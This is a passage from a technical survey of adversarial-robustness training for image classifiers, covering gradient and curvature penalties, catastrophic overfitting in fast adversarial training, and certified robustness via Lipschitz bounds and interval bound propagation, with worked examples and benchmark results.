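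### When the norm is squared

Many gradient penalties use the square of the norm. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, derived the square by replacing the attacker's fixed radius with a cost. The attacker may make a change of any size but pays ‖δ‖²/(2τ) for it, where a larger τ makes changes cheaper. To first order, the best change of length t gains

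t · ‖g‖* − t²/(2τ).

This is largest at t = τ · ‖g‖*, where it equals (τ/2) · ‖g‖*². The penalty is now the squared norm and its weight is τ/2. The constant τ is not a radius, because the length of the attack varies from image to image and is greatest where the loss is steepest. Finlay and Oberman's full derivation includes a curvature term that increases the weight, but they fold everything into a single constant λ, equal to 2β, and tune that. (For a fixed radius they print the weight on the unsquared norm as one over the radius. The derivation gives the radius itself.)

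Squaring the gradient norm makes the penalty act mainly on the images with the largest gradients. If one image's gradient is ten times as large as another's, its penalty is ten times as large with the plain norm and a hundred times as large with the square. The squared penalty therefore has little effect on images where the gradient is already small.

The same reasoning covers attacks that shift the positions of pixels slightly instead of changing their values. *Improving Resistance to Adversarial Deformations by Regularizing Gradients* (Xia and Li, 2020) penalised the gradient of the loss with respect to those shifts. To reach similar clean accuracy, this penalty needed weights of 400 to 1,000, while an input-gradient penalty needed 3,000 to 7,000.

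On CIFAR-10 with VGG-11, an older 11-layer network, the shift penalty at a weight of 400 gave 84.4% accuracy on clean images and 58.6% under a multi-step deformation attack. The input-gradient penalty at a weight of 5,000 gave 84.0% and 47.6%. Training directly on deformed images gave 82.8% and 66.3%, the best of the three against this attack. But against an attack that solves an optimisation problem for each image, the shift penalty at a weight of 700 gave 63.3% accuracy, compared with 48.6% for training on deformed images.

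### KL and squared error at a small radius

Penalties that compare two predictions also simplify when the radius is small. Let J be the Jacobian, a table with one row per class and one column per input value, whose entries are the derivatives of the class probabilities with respect to the input values. A small change δ then changes the probabilities by about Jδ. If p_k is the clean probability of class k and (Jδ)_k is the change in it, the two main measures become

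squared error ≈ sum of (Jδ)_k²

KL divergence ≈ ½ · sum of (Jδ)_k² / p_k.

The KL divergence has no first-order term because the changes in the probabilities must add up to zero. Swapping the clean and attacked predictions gives the same limit, so their order matters only at larger radii.

Both expressions are quadratic forms in δ, so the TRADES penalty grows with the square of the distance near the clean input. They equal δᵀJᵀJδ and, for KL, ½δᵀJᵀDJδ, where D is a diagonal matrix with entries 1/p_k. Under the Euclidean norm, the worst case is ε² times the largest eigenvalue of JᵀJ or ½JᵀDJ, respectively. Virtual adversarial training uses this fact to find its perturbation quickly. Under the maximum norm there is no such formula, and an attack is still the practical way to find the worst δ.

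In the logistic example at ε = 0.1, the KL limit is 0.0067 and the exact divergence is 0.0071. For squared error, the values are 0.0040 and 0.0048. With two classes, the ratio of the squared-error limit to the KL limit is 4p(1 − p), where p is the probability of either class. This ratio is 1 for an undecided model and 0.04 for a model that is 99% confident, so on confident predictions squared error penalises small shifts much less than KL does at the same β.

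The quadratic form for KL is also exactly the average of ½(g · δ)² when g is the loss gradient for a label drawn at random from the model's own prediction. At a small radius, TRADES therefore acts like a squared gradient penalty that weights every label by its predicted probability, whereas an ordinary gradient penalty uses only the correct label.

### Penalising the Jacobian directly

A developer can also penalise the size of J without choosing any δ. One common choice is the sum of its squared entries, which is at least ‖Jδ‖² for every δ of Euclidean length 1. Computing the full Jacobian takes one backward pass per class (10 on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet), whereas the loss gradient takes only one. Approximations that use a few random combinations of the classes need fewer passes.

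Seck, Loosli and Canu (2019), in *L1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense*, penalised the sum of the absolute entries of the Jacobian of the model's outputs with respect to its input. They chose the Jacobian because, unlike the gradient of the loss, it does not contain the model's error as a factor. That factor makes the loss gradient small on images that the model already classifies well, even if the outputs are still sensitive to the input.

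Seck and colleagues tested an input-gradient penalty on three small MNIST networks, using FGSM attacks with a radius of 0.3. In the best network, raising the penalty's weight from 0.1 to 10 increased accuracy under attack from 22.6% to 46.0%, while clean accuracy stayed at about 99.4%. In the worst, accuracy under attack was only 6.4% with a weight of 50. The results varied widely between runs, and the researchers concluded that the penalty was clearly not enough to make a model robust.

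They then added the penalty to adversarial training. In a fully connected network, accuracy under FGSM rose from 95.5% without the penalty to 97.3% at a weight of 50, but fell to 94.7% at a weight of 1,000. To save time, they used a simplified penalty in these runs, which summed the derivatives of all the outputs for each pixel before taking the absolute value. Positive and negative derivatives cancel in that sum, and if the outputs are probabilities, the sum is always zero. Training and testing also used only FGSM attacks, so the gain is weak evidence for the Jacobian penalty.

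### Small gradients without robustness

Training can shrink the input gradient without making the model more robust. In the earlier logistic example, multiplying both weights by 0.1 reduces the score from 1.5 to 0.15 and the ℓ1 norm of the gradient from 0.547 to 0.139. The decision boundary does not move, so an attack of radius 0.5 still reaches it exactly. The standard loss rises from 0.201 to 0.621, which counts against this change, but once β exceeds about 1.03, the less confident model has the lower total loss on this input.

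Multiplying the weights by 10 also brings the penalty close to zero, through the saturation that causes gradient masking. Misclassified training inputs limit this effect, because their gradients are very large in such a model. Finlay and Oberman make the same point with a lower bound on the size of a successful attack. The bound is large only if the gradient is small, the clean loss is well below the level at which the model errs, and the first-order estimate is accurate throughout the radius.

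The estimate is particularly prone to error in networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive values unchanged and replace negative values with zero. For example, a unit that computes max(0, 100x − 1) has a derivative of zero at x = 0, so a gradient penalty there is also zero. But its output starts to rise at x = 0.01 and reaches 2 at x = 0.03, which is inside the usual radius for CIFAR-10. If the ReLU is replaced with a GELU, a smooth relative, the derivative at x = 0 is about −8.3, so the penalty is nonzero and can reduce the size of the derivative.

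### From double backpropagation to finite differences

Gradient penalties are much older than the study of adversarial examples. Drucker and Le Cun (1992), in *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*, added a term based on the Jacobian to the usual training loss to improve networks' performance on new, unaltered inputs. The method is named for its two backward passes. The first finds the input gradient, and the second differentiates the size of that gradient with respect to the parameters. Drucker and Le Cun found that the method produced smaller weights, which kept the neurons in the linear part of their range more of the time.

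Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, turned the method into a defence, using cross-entropy as the standard loss and the squared Euclidean norm of its input gradient as the penalty. They tested it on MNIST, SVHN and notMNIST, a set of letters in different typefaces. Their models resisted FGSM examples made for other models better than undefended networks did, and at large radii they generally did better than adversarially trained ones. However, Ross and Doshi-Velez's models seemed vulnerable to examples made from their own gradients.

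Ross and Doshi-Velez's method of choosing the weight may have contributed. They took the value with the highest validation accuracy against FGSM examples from other models, as long as the model stayed at least 97% as accurate on normal images. This rule favors resistance to a weak attack. Their accuracy tests also relied on single-step attacks and did not include PGD.

Zhang and colleagues included the method in their TRADES experiments and got a much worse result. On CIFAR-10, a wide network with the gradient penalty had 95.34% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD at a radius of 0.031. An ordinary network of the same design had 95.29% clean accuracy. A penalty strong enough to change the network would normally have lowered clean accuracy somewhat, so the most likely explanation is that the weight was far too small. The result is a good reason not to set the weight arbitrarily,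 but it does not show what a stronger penalty could do.

Finlay and Oberman avoided double backpropagation by measuring the slope of the loss directly. They compute g, take a step of length h = 0.01 in its direction d, and use

‖g‖² ≈ ( [L(x + h · d) − L(x)] / h )²

as the penalty, with d held fixed during the parameter update. This needs only ordinary backward passes, and on CIFAR-10 networks it was about 50% faster than double backpropagation. For attacks under the maximum norm, d is the sign of each derivative divided by √N, where N is the number of input values. Each pixel value then moves by only about 0.05/255. The method is in effect a tiny one-step attack, and it penalises some of the curvature over that step as well as the gradient. Dividing by √N also means that the formula gives the squared ℓ1 norm divided by N, so their λ is not comparable with a weight on the full norm.

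They trained ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked 1,000 images with four methods, one of which uses no gradients. They counted an image as misclassified if any of the attacks succeeded.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 2/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.64% | 29.18% | 1.06% | 2.1 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 0.1 | 93.55% | 75.08% | 29.59% | 5.2 |
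| Gradient penalty, λ = 1 | 90.98% | 81.53% | 41.31% | 5.2 |
| Adversarial training at 2/255 | 93.83% | 83.20% | 46.10% | 10.8 |
| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 83.67% | 77.14% | 53.98% | 12.1 |

Finlay and Oberman describe the penalty as competitive with adversarial training in a fraction of the time. The penalty does save time, but adversarial training at 2/255 beat both penalised models on all three measures of accuracy. At 8/255, the best penalised model was almost 13 points behind the model trained at that radius.

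The reduced computation made training on ImageNet feasible with four consumer graphics cards. Training took about 34 hours at λ = 1, compared with 20 for an ordinary network. At a radius of 2/255, the correct label was among the model's five most probable classes for 47.21% of images, up from 9.79% for the ordinary network. At 8/255, the share was 4.07%.

### Smooth activations on ImageNet

In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) make the strongest case for gradient penalties. They trained a Swin Transformer, an image network with smooth activation functions, on ImageNet. Their loss was 0.8 times the cross-entropy plus 1.2 · ε times the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient, with ε = 4/255. They write the radius as ε/0.225 because they rescale the pixel values before training. Relative to the cross-entropy, the penalty has weight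 β = 1.2ε/0.8 = 1.5ε, close to the natural weight of ε.

The comparison model was trained with three-step PGD and a leading 2023 recipe for adversarial training. Both models started from the same kind of pre-trained network. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at three radii.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.75 |
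| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 1.85 |
| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 2.94 |

The gradient penalty's robust accuracy at 4/255 was 4.54 points lower than adversarial training's, but its clean accuracy was slightly higher and each batch took 63% as long. Increasing β to about 2.3ε closed only a fifth of the robustness gap, raising robust accuracy to 52.48% and lowering clean accuracy to about 76.2%. The gap almost disappears at the smaller radii, though adversarial training might have done better there if it had also trained at a smaller radius.

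Gradient masking does not seem to explain these numbers. AutoAttack includes a gradient-free attack. Doubling the steps of its other attacks raised their success rate by only 0.02 points, and adding further attacks raised it by 0.08. PGD examples made on the penalised model were more effective against it than examples made on the adversarially trained model, as expected if the penalised model's gradients are informative.

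Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues varied the activation function to find out why earlier gradient penalties had done so much worse. They took a pre-trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer network with ReLUs, and made copies that used GELUs or SiLUs (another smooth variant) instead. After a short period of ordinary training to repair the damage from the swap, they trained each version with both methods. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255.

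| Activation | Gradient penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% / 6.82% | 59.46% / 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% / 30.00% | 59.34% / 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% / 30.58% | 60.58% / 33.40% |

Switching from ReLU to GELU added 23 points of robust accuracy with the gradient penalty and one point with adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute the difference to double backpropagation, which differentiates the gradient. In a ReLU network, the gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off, and the derivative of the penalty does not include the jump. A parameter update that should lower the penalty can therefore raise it.

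Training collapsed even in smooth networks when the optimiser was non-adaptive or the initial learning rate was too high, because the gradient norm changes drastically in the first steps. Zhang and colleagues' test used the same settings as TRADES, with a learning rate of 0.1, so a larger weight might have failed there for a different reason. Some gradient penalties do work with ReLUs, since Finlay and Oberman's networks had them and still gained robustness. Their finite differences compare the loss at two points, so they can reflect some of the ReLUs that switch on or off between those points.

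On CIFAR-10 the evidence is weaker. With a PreActResNet-18 at 8/255, the gradient penalty reached 77.74% clean accuracy and 39.60% under AutoAttack, while adversarial training reached 69.81% and 42.05%. But that adversarial training result is a poor baseline, since Pang and colleagues got 82.46% and 48.39% from plain adversarial training on a ResNet-18. The gradient penalty's robust accuracy is almost nine points lower than theirs.

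### Where the remaining gap comes from

The average Euclidean length of the gradient at clean images is 0.31 in both of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' ImageNet models. Along the path of an attack, however, the gradient grows faster in the penalised model. Its training controlled the slope only at the clean image, and the loss can bend upwards from there.

The penalty may also control the input gradient less well on new images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found a striking difference between gradient norms on training and test images, and suggested that a network's gradients may drift back towards their values before training on images away from the training set.

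Under the first-order theory, FGSM training is equivalent to the gradient penalty, but on ImageNet FGSM training collapsed partway through. At one point the model had 52% accuracy under FGSM and 9.78% under 100-step PGD. A network can learn to resist a single step of length ε by bending the loss surface between x and the end of the step, which the theory assumes does not happen. The gradient penalty takes no step of that length, and it did not collapse in the same way.

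Training on the gradient's direction alone also gives some robustness. In robust models, the input gradient is largest around the edges of objects, while in ordinary models it looks like noise. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a model with a penalty that encouraged class gradients to line up with image edges, regardless of the gradients' size. Its clean accuracy was 76.80%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 35.02%, well below the other two robust models but far above the 0% of ordinary training.

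They also tried penalising the gradient at altered images. Adding random noise to the images before computing the penalty raised robust accuracy by about 0.4 points. Starting from the adversarially trained model and penalising the gradient at attacked images for one epoch gave 56.49% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 76.62% clean accuracy. Compared with adversarial training alone, robust accuracy was 0.37 points higher and clean accuracy was 0.58 points lower. This method requires running the attack again.

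## What do penalties on curvature add?

A gradient penalty controls the slope of the loss only at the clean image, so it misses any upward bend within the radius. In the logistic example at ε = 0.5, the first-order estimate was 0.475 and the true worst case was 0.693. The next term in the approximation uses the Hessian H, the table of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input values:

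L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g · δ + ½ · δᵀHδ.

For this classifier, δᵀHδ is p(1 − p) times the square of the change in score, where p = 0.818 is the probability of the correct label. The attack lowers the score by 1.5, so the new term, ½δᵀHδ, is ½ · 0.149 · 2.25 = 0.168. Adding it raises the estimate to 0.643 and removes about three quarters of the error.

### How curvature shortens an attack

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, worked out how the gradient and the curvature together limit robustness when there are two classes. Let c be the rise in loss needed to change the model's answer, and ν the largest eigenvalue of H, which is the curvature in the direction where the loss bends upwards fastest. If the quadratic approximation holds, the shortest successful attack has a Euclidean length of at least

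(‖g‖/ν) · ( √(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1 ).

The bound is exact when the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature, as it does in the logistic example. There c = 0.492, ‖g‖ = 0.408 and ν = 0.746, so the bound is 0.72. The true distance to the decision boundary is 0.67, while the first-order estimate, c/‖g‖, is 1.21. As the gradient shrinks to zero, the length of the shortest attack approaches √(2c/ν). A gradient penalty could therefore reduce the gradient to zero and still leave the model open to short attacks wherever ν is large.

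High curvature also makes weak attacks less effective. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 4/255, and it kept 38.0% accuracy under single-step FGSM but 0.2% under 20-step PGD. After they fine-tuned it on adversarial examples, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%. Fine-tuning had greatly reduced the curvature, so one gradient step was almost as effective as twenty.

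### CURE

To find out whether low curvature causes robustness or merely accompanies it, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues penalised curvature directly, without training on attacked images. Their method, CURE, takes a step of length h in the direction z, the sign of the gradient scaled to length 1, and measures how much the gradient changes:

R = ‖ ∇L(x + h · z) − ∇L(x) ‖².

For small h, this is about h² · ‖Hz‖². They chose the gradient's sign because the loss tends to bend most in roughly that direction. A finite step also suits ReLU networks, whose logits are piecewise linear and so have second derivatives of zero almost everywhere. The penalty needs two backward passes, versus around ten for a strong attack. They applied it only for the last 20 epochs, starting from an ordinary trained network, with a weight β of 4 for a ResNet-18 and 8 for a wide network. Each cell gives clean accuracy,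 then accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255.

| Network | Ordinary | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.9% / 0.0% | 81.2% / 36.3% | 79.4% / 43.7% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 94.6% / 0.0% | 83.1% / 41.4% | 87.3% / 45.8% |

CURE produced most of the robustness of adversarial training, which supports the idea that curvature matters. On the wide network, though, it trailed adversarial training by more than four points on both measures. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that third and higher derivatives, or poorly tuned values of β and h, may explain the gap. Gradient masking seems unlikely to explain much of the robustness, since accuracy fell only to 41.1% with 100 PGD steps and was 44.5% under a gradient-free attack.

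CURE measures the curvature of the loss. Cross-entropy is curved even when the score is linear, so the penalty also affects linear models, which can be fragile even though their scores have no curvature. In the logistic example, the gradient has length (1 − p)‖w‖, where w is the vector of weights, and the curvature is p(1 − p)‖w‖². Shrinking the weights reduces both without moving the decision boundary, so CURE has the same loophole as a gradient penalty.

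### Local linearity regularisation

CURE checks the bend in one direction. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, instead search the whole radius for the point where the first-order estimate is most wrong. They call the error at that point

γ = max | L(x + δ) − L(x) − g · δ |,

and it follows directly that, for every permitted δ,

| L(x + δ) − L(x) | ≤ | g · δ | + γ.

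In the logistic example at ε = 0.5, γ is 0.218 and the largest g · δ is 0.274. Their sum, 0.492, equals the rise in loss from 0.201 to 0.693. Local linearity regularisation (LLR) therefore adds two penalties to the standard loss, γ and | g · δ |, with δ taken from the search for γ. Qin and colleagues also weight the standard loss. Dividing the penalty weights by that weight gives β = 2 for γ and 1.5 for the gradient term on CIFAR-10, and 1 and 2 on ImageNet at 4/255. Both terms have a weight of 1 in the bound.

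Under certain approximations, γ provably limits the gradient term, so penalizing γ alone should be enough. In practice, penalizing the gradient term as well helped, most of all on ImageNet, where removing that penalty lowered robust accuracy from 47.0% to 41.3%.

LLR's training time depends on how many steps the search takes. On ImageNet, two steps were enough, compared with 30 for adversarial training, and LLR trained in 7 hours instead of 36 on 128 of Google's TPU chips. The LLR model had 72.7% clean and 47.0% robust accuracy at 4/255, compared with 69.2% and 39.7% for adversarial training. Qin and colleagues tested only 1,000 images, but a gap of seven points is well beyond sampling error. At 16/255, robust accuracy was about 6% for both methods, and LLR's clean accuracy was almost 13 points lower.

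On CIFAR-10 the search took 10 or 15 steps, so it saved little or no computation over adversarial training. Qin and colleagues retrained the competing methods with softplus, a smooth activation function, on a WideResNet-28-8. Their strongest attack targeted every wrong class, with 200 steps and 20 random starts.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Untargeted attack | Every wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
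| Adversarial training | 85.11% | 53.96% | 48.79% |
| CURE | 84.31% | 47.28% | 45.43% |
| TRADES | 87.40% | 50.46% | 49.48% |
| LLR | 86.83% | 52.99% | 51.13% |

Adversarial training leads under the untargeted attack and LLR leads under the stronger one, which lowered LLR's accuracy by less than two points. This is expected if a more linear loss is easier to attack, which makes robustness easier to measure. LLR's lead over TRADES is modest. Under the same attack, Qin and colleagues' best LLR model kept 52.81% accuracy and the original TRADES model, on a wider network, kept 52.58%, though LLR's clean accuracy was 1.4 points higher.

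Qin and colleagues also retested a published CURE model, which had 80.76% clean accuracy and 37.57% accuracy under the strongest attack. The CURE model they retrained themselves, shown in the table, is almost eight points more robust. They attribute the strength of their retrained baselines largely to the learning-rate schedule.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Curvature matters most in adversarial training that uses a single attack step, which takes little compute but can fail abruptly. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) trained a ResNet-18 with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Around epoch 23, its accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its FGSM accuracy jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. In the experiments of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, the FGSM run on ImageNet that collapsed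 partway through showed a similar gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy.

FGSM finds the worst input only if the gradient points the same way everywhere within the radius. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured this with gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the gradients at x and at a random nearby point. It is 1 when the gradients are parallel and 0 when they are at right angles. In the epoch when robustness collapsed, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05, and the model had learned to resist only the endpoint of the FGSM step.

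*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) shows the same thing by varying the step length. In a collapsed model trained at 8/255, accuracy was high after a step of 6/255 but fell sharply after a step of only 2/255.

The collapse can also occur in a shallow network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it in a network with one layer of four filters, one of which had become an edge detector that amplifies noise. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

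A popular remedy is to start the FGSM step from a random point. On CIFAR-10 this raised the largest radius at which training still worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was again zero. Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that the random start helps only because it makes the average change to the input smaller. Plain FGSM with a smaller step of 7/255 gave 45.35% robust accuracy at 8/255, close to the 45.60% with the random start.

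Adding a second attack step does not always prevent the collapse either. Qin and colleagues' two-step adversarial training ended with 0% robust accuracy, while LLR with two steps, using γ alone, reached 44.50%. However, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a robust model with two steps at 8/255. They used a different learning-rate schedule and sign-based steps, so the failure in Qin and colleagues' experiment may be due as much to the training recipe as to the number of steps.

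### Gradient alignment and its weight

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's penalty, GradAlign, is 1 minus the gradient alignment:

R = 1 − cos( ∇L(x), ∇L(x + η) ),

where η is random noise within the radius. They add β · R to the loss on FGSM examples. The penalty ignores the gradient's length, so a model cannot reduce it just by becoming less confident. As with RPAT, a two-class linear model always has a penalty of zero, and GradAlign gave no significant robustness when they used it without adversarial examples.

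The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under 50-step PGD, for models trained and tested at the same radius on CIFAR-10.

| Training method | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.16% / 0.02% | 73.76% / 0.00% |
| FGSM, random start | 84.32% / 45.10% | 72.18% / 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 81.00% / 47.58% | 58.46% / 28.88% |
| Two-step PGD | 82.15% / 48.43% | 68.65% / 9.92% |
| Ten-step PGD | 81.88% / 50.04% | 60.28% / 33.24% |

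At 16/255, GradAlign was the only one-step method that avoided collapse. Its clean accuracy was about 14 points lower than that of the collapsed models, but ten-step PGD training had nearly the same clean accuracy, so most of this loss comes from being robust at such a large radius. At 8/255, the random start also avoided collapse, and GradAlign's robust accuracy was 2.48 points higher than the random start's, while its clean accuracy was 3.32 points lower. GradAlign takes about three times as long as plain FGSM training because it differentiates gradients. Two-step PGD computes only 50% more gradients than FGSM, and at 8/255 it had higher clean and robust accuracy than GradAlign.

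Whether the collapse happens depends on the penalty's weight, β. In a sweep at radius 16/255, small values of β left some or all runs with no robustness. The best value was 2, anything from 0.25 to 4 gave at least 26% robust accuracy, and larger values lowered it slowly. A larger radius also requires a larger weight. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used 0.2 at 8/255 and 2 at 16/255 on CIFAR-10, and 2.5 at 8/255 on SVHN. They chose these values on test images, which makes the results look slightly better than they should.

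The penalty does not help when training is not at risk of collapse. Adding it to two-step PGD at 8/255 lowered clean accuracy by a point and robust accuracy by 0.67 points. On ImageNet, plain FGSM training did not collapse at 2/255, 4/255 or 6/255, and adding GradAlign left robust accuracy the same or slightly lower.

Other penalties can also prevent the collapse. Combined with FGSM at 8/255, a squared gradient penalty with a weight of 1,000 gave 77.47% clean and 46.69% robust accuracy, and CURE with a weight of 700 gave 80.20% and 47.25%. GradAlign also prevented the collapse, with a weight of 0.2. At 16/255, CURE reached 25.38% robust accuracy with a weight of 20,000, while the gradient penalty averaged 13.64% and varied widely between runs.

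GradAlign's advantage shrinks a little under AutoAttack. Andriushchenko and Flammarion retested their models at 8/255 and got 44.54% for GradAlign, compared with 42.80% for the random start. At 16/255, GradAlign's robust accuracy fell by more than eight points under AutoAttack, to 20.56%. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists 43.92% for GradAlign and 42.80% for the random start at 8/255, with GradAlign 3.24 points behind on clean accuracy. The CURE and LLR figures above come from attacks older than AutoAttack, so they are not directly comparable with these.

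### Using curvature to set the attack step

Teymourian and colleagues put second-order information into the attack instead of the loss. Along the FGSM direction s, the sign of the gradient, a step of size a changes the loss by about

a · ‖g‖₁ + ½ · a² · sᵀHs.

If the curvature sᵀHs is negative, the loss peaks at step size a = ‖g‖₁ / |sᵀHs| and falls beyond it. If the curvature is positive, as in the logistic example, the longest permitted step raises the loss most. Training already computes a gradient at each end of the attack step, and the difference between the two gives the curvature with almost no extra computation. SORA keeps a running average of this estimate, uses it to set the maximum step for the next batch, and gives every input value its own random step up to that maximum.

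The angle between the same two gradients also works as a warning. In one FGSM run, the gradients began to fall out of alignment about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM visibly diverged from accuracy under PGD.

On CIFAR-10, SORA used the longest permitted step almost throughout training, so its curvature rule rarely shortened the step. The rule mattered more on PathMNIST, a medical-image benchmark, where removing it cut SORA's accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.56% to 17.23%. With the rule, SORA had 84.88% clean accuracy and 35.54% under AutoAttack at 8/255, while N-FGSM, which relies on stronger random noise, had 74.86% and 1.90%. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, SORA's accuracy was higher than N-FGSM's by 7.88 points on clean images and 3.04 points under AutoAttack.

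These comparisons used one set of hyperparameters per method across all datasets, which puts methods that need retuning at a disadvantage. Teymourian and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that tuning uses up the time fast training is meant to save. They also searched for better settings for several competitors, and found none that worked on PathMNIST without a significant loss on other datasets. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) likewise holds the architecture, training schedule and data fixed across more than twenty fast methods.

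### Low-confidence images and the accuracy trade-off

Zhao and colleagues link catastrophic overfitting to the loss of clean accuracy through the images that are hardest for the model to classify. They sorted each CIFAR-10 training batch into four groups by the model's confidence and raised the radius to 16/255 for one group at a time, leaving the others at 8/255. Training stayed stable when the high-confidence group had the larger radius but tended to collapse when the low-confidence group did. The model already misclassified most images in the low-confidence group.

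They then divided each batch into 32 groups and lowered the radius of one group to 4/255. Doing this for the least confident group raised clean accuracy by 1.06 points and accuracy under PGD by 0.47. The gain under PGD is about the size of the differences between runs, but robustness did not fall. Wang and colleagues found similar results for boundary images.

Zhao and colleagues built on this with a method called DDG, which sets each image's radius between 4/255 and 12/255 according to confidence. It also adjusts the training labels of misclassified images and penalises the change in the model's output over the attack step, weighting this penalty more heavily for misclassified images and those with a small radius. DDG reached 59.33% accuracy under 50-step PGD, compared with 47.63% for GradAlign. Part of that lead may be specific to PGD, since MART's accuracy in the same comparison was almost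 six points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD.

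## Can the penalty come with a guarantee?

Certified accuracy counts only the test images that the model classifies correctly and that come with a proof that no change within the radius can make the model misclassify them, so it does not depend on the choice of attack. Developers can make such proofs possible by penalising an upper limit on how far the model's output can move.

### Lipschitz constants and margins

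The Lipschitz constant K of a score is the largest ratio between a change in the score and the change in the input that produces it, over all pairs of inputs. If a two-class model has a score of m at x, a change of size ε leaves a score of at least m − K · ε. The answer therefore cannot flip as long as ε is below

certified radius = m / K.

The earlier logistic classifier has weights (2, −1) and a score of 1.5 at the input (1, 0.5). Under the maximum norm, K is 2 + 1 = 3 and the certified radius is 0.5. Under the Euclidean norm, K is √5, or about 2.24, and the radius is 0.67. Both radii equal the true distance to the decision boundary, because a linear score can fall at its maximum rate all the way to the boundary. With more than two classes, m is the correct class's logit minus a wrong class's logit, and K is the Lipschitz constant of that difference. The certified radius is then the smallest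 m/K over the wrong classes.

Rescaling the weights leaves the radius unchanged, because the margin m and K change by the same factor. Reducing K increases the radius only if the margin shrinks proportionally less, so the standard loss has to keep the margin large while the penalty reduces K.

Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018), in *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust*, proposed adding β · K to the standard loss, where K is the network's Lipschitz constant. K equals the largest gradient norm anywhere in the input space. That space is too large to search, so they approximate K with the largest gradient norm in each training batch. They warn that the largest gradient norm on the training data can grossly underestimate K, so the approximation works like the local gradient penalties and provides no guarantee.

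A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, and a linear layer's constant is a norm of its weight matrix, so a safe upper limit is easy to compute. But this limit can be far larger than the true constant. Suppose one layer turns a number x into the pair x and −x, ReLUs set the negative one to zero, and the next layer subtracts the second value from the first. The result is x again, so the true constant is 1. Each weight matrix has norm √2, so the product is 2. Ten such blocks in a row still return x, but the product is now 1,024, and a margin of 1 certifies a radius of about 0.001 instead of 1. Finlay and colleagues note that the gap can grow exponentially with the number of layers, because the product leaves out the effect of the activation functions. Penalizing the product also shrinks weights that don't harm robustness.

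The alternative is to build every layer so that its Lipschitz constant cannot exceed 1. The product of the constants then stays at most 1 throughout training, and there is no penalty weight to tune, although the loss still determines how large a margin training aims for. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023) compares ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 with SortNet, a 2022 architecture of this kind for the maximum norm. At 8/255, SortNet had 54.84% clean and 40.39% certified accuracy, compared with 53.35% and 35.44% for the paper's best ReLU network. At 2/255, a ReLU network did better, with 80.09% clean and 63.78% certified accuracy, compared with 67.72% and 56.94% for SortNet.

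### Interval bound propagation

The ReLU networks in that comparison used interval bound propagation (IBP), which *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes as the core of all recent leading methods of certified training. IBP replaces each input value with an interval and computes the interval that each later value must lie in. For a layer with weights W and offsets b,

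new centre = W · centre + b, and new half-width = |W| · half-width,

where |W| contains the absolute weights. A ReLU is then applied to both ends of the interval.

In the logistic example with a radius of 0.5, the input intervals have centres 1 and 0.5 and half-widths of 0.5. The score has centre 2 · 1 − 1 · 0.5 = 1.5 and half-width 2 · 0.5 + 1 · 0.5 = 1.5, so it lies between 0 and 3. Cross-entropy at the lower end is 0.693, which equals the true worst-case loss. At a radius of 0.6, the score's interval runs from −0.3 to 3.3, and a ReLU would raise the lower end to 0.

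The interval is exact for a single linear layer, but combining layers introduces errors. Let s be the score above, with an interval from 0 to 3, and suppose the next layer computes ReLU(s + 1) − ReLU(s), which is always 1. IBP treats the two terms as independent, with intervals from 1 to 4 and from 0 to 3, so its interval for the difference runs from −2 to 4. If this difference is the model's final score for the correct class, the true worst-case loss is 0.313, while the loss at IBP's lower bound is 2.127.

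The worst loss within the radius is at least the loss at an attacked input and at most L_ver, the loss at the lower bound. Training on L_ver pushes the network towards weights that give narrow intervals, which restricts what it can learn.

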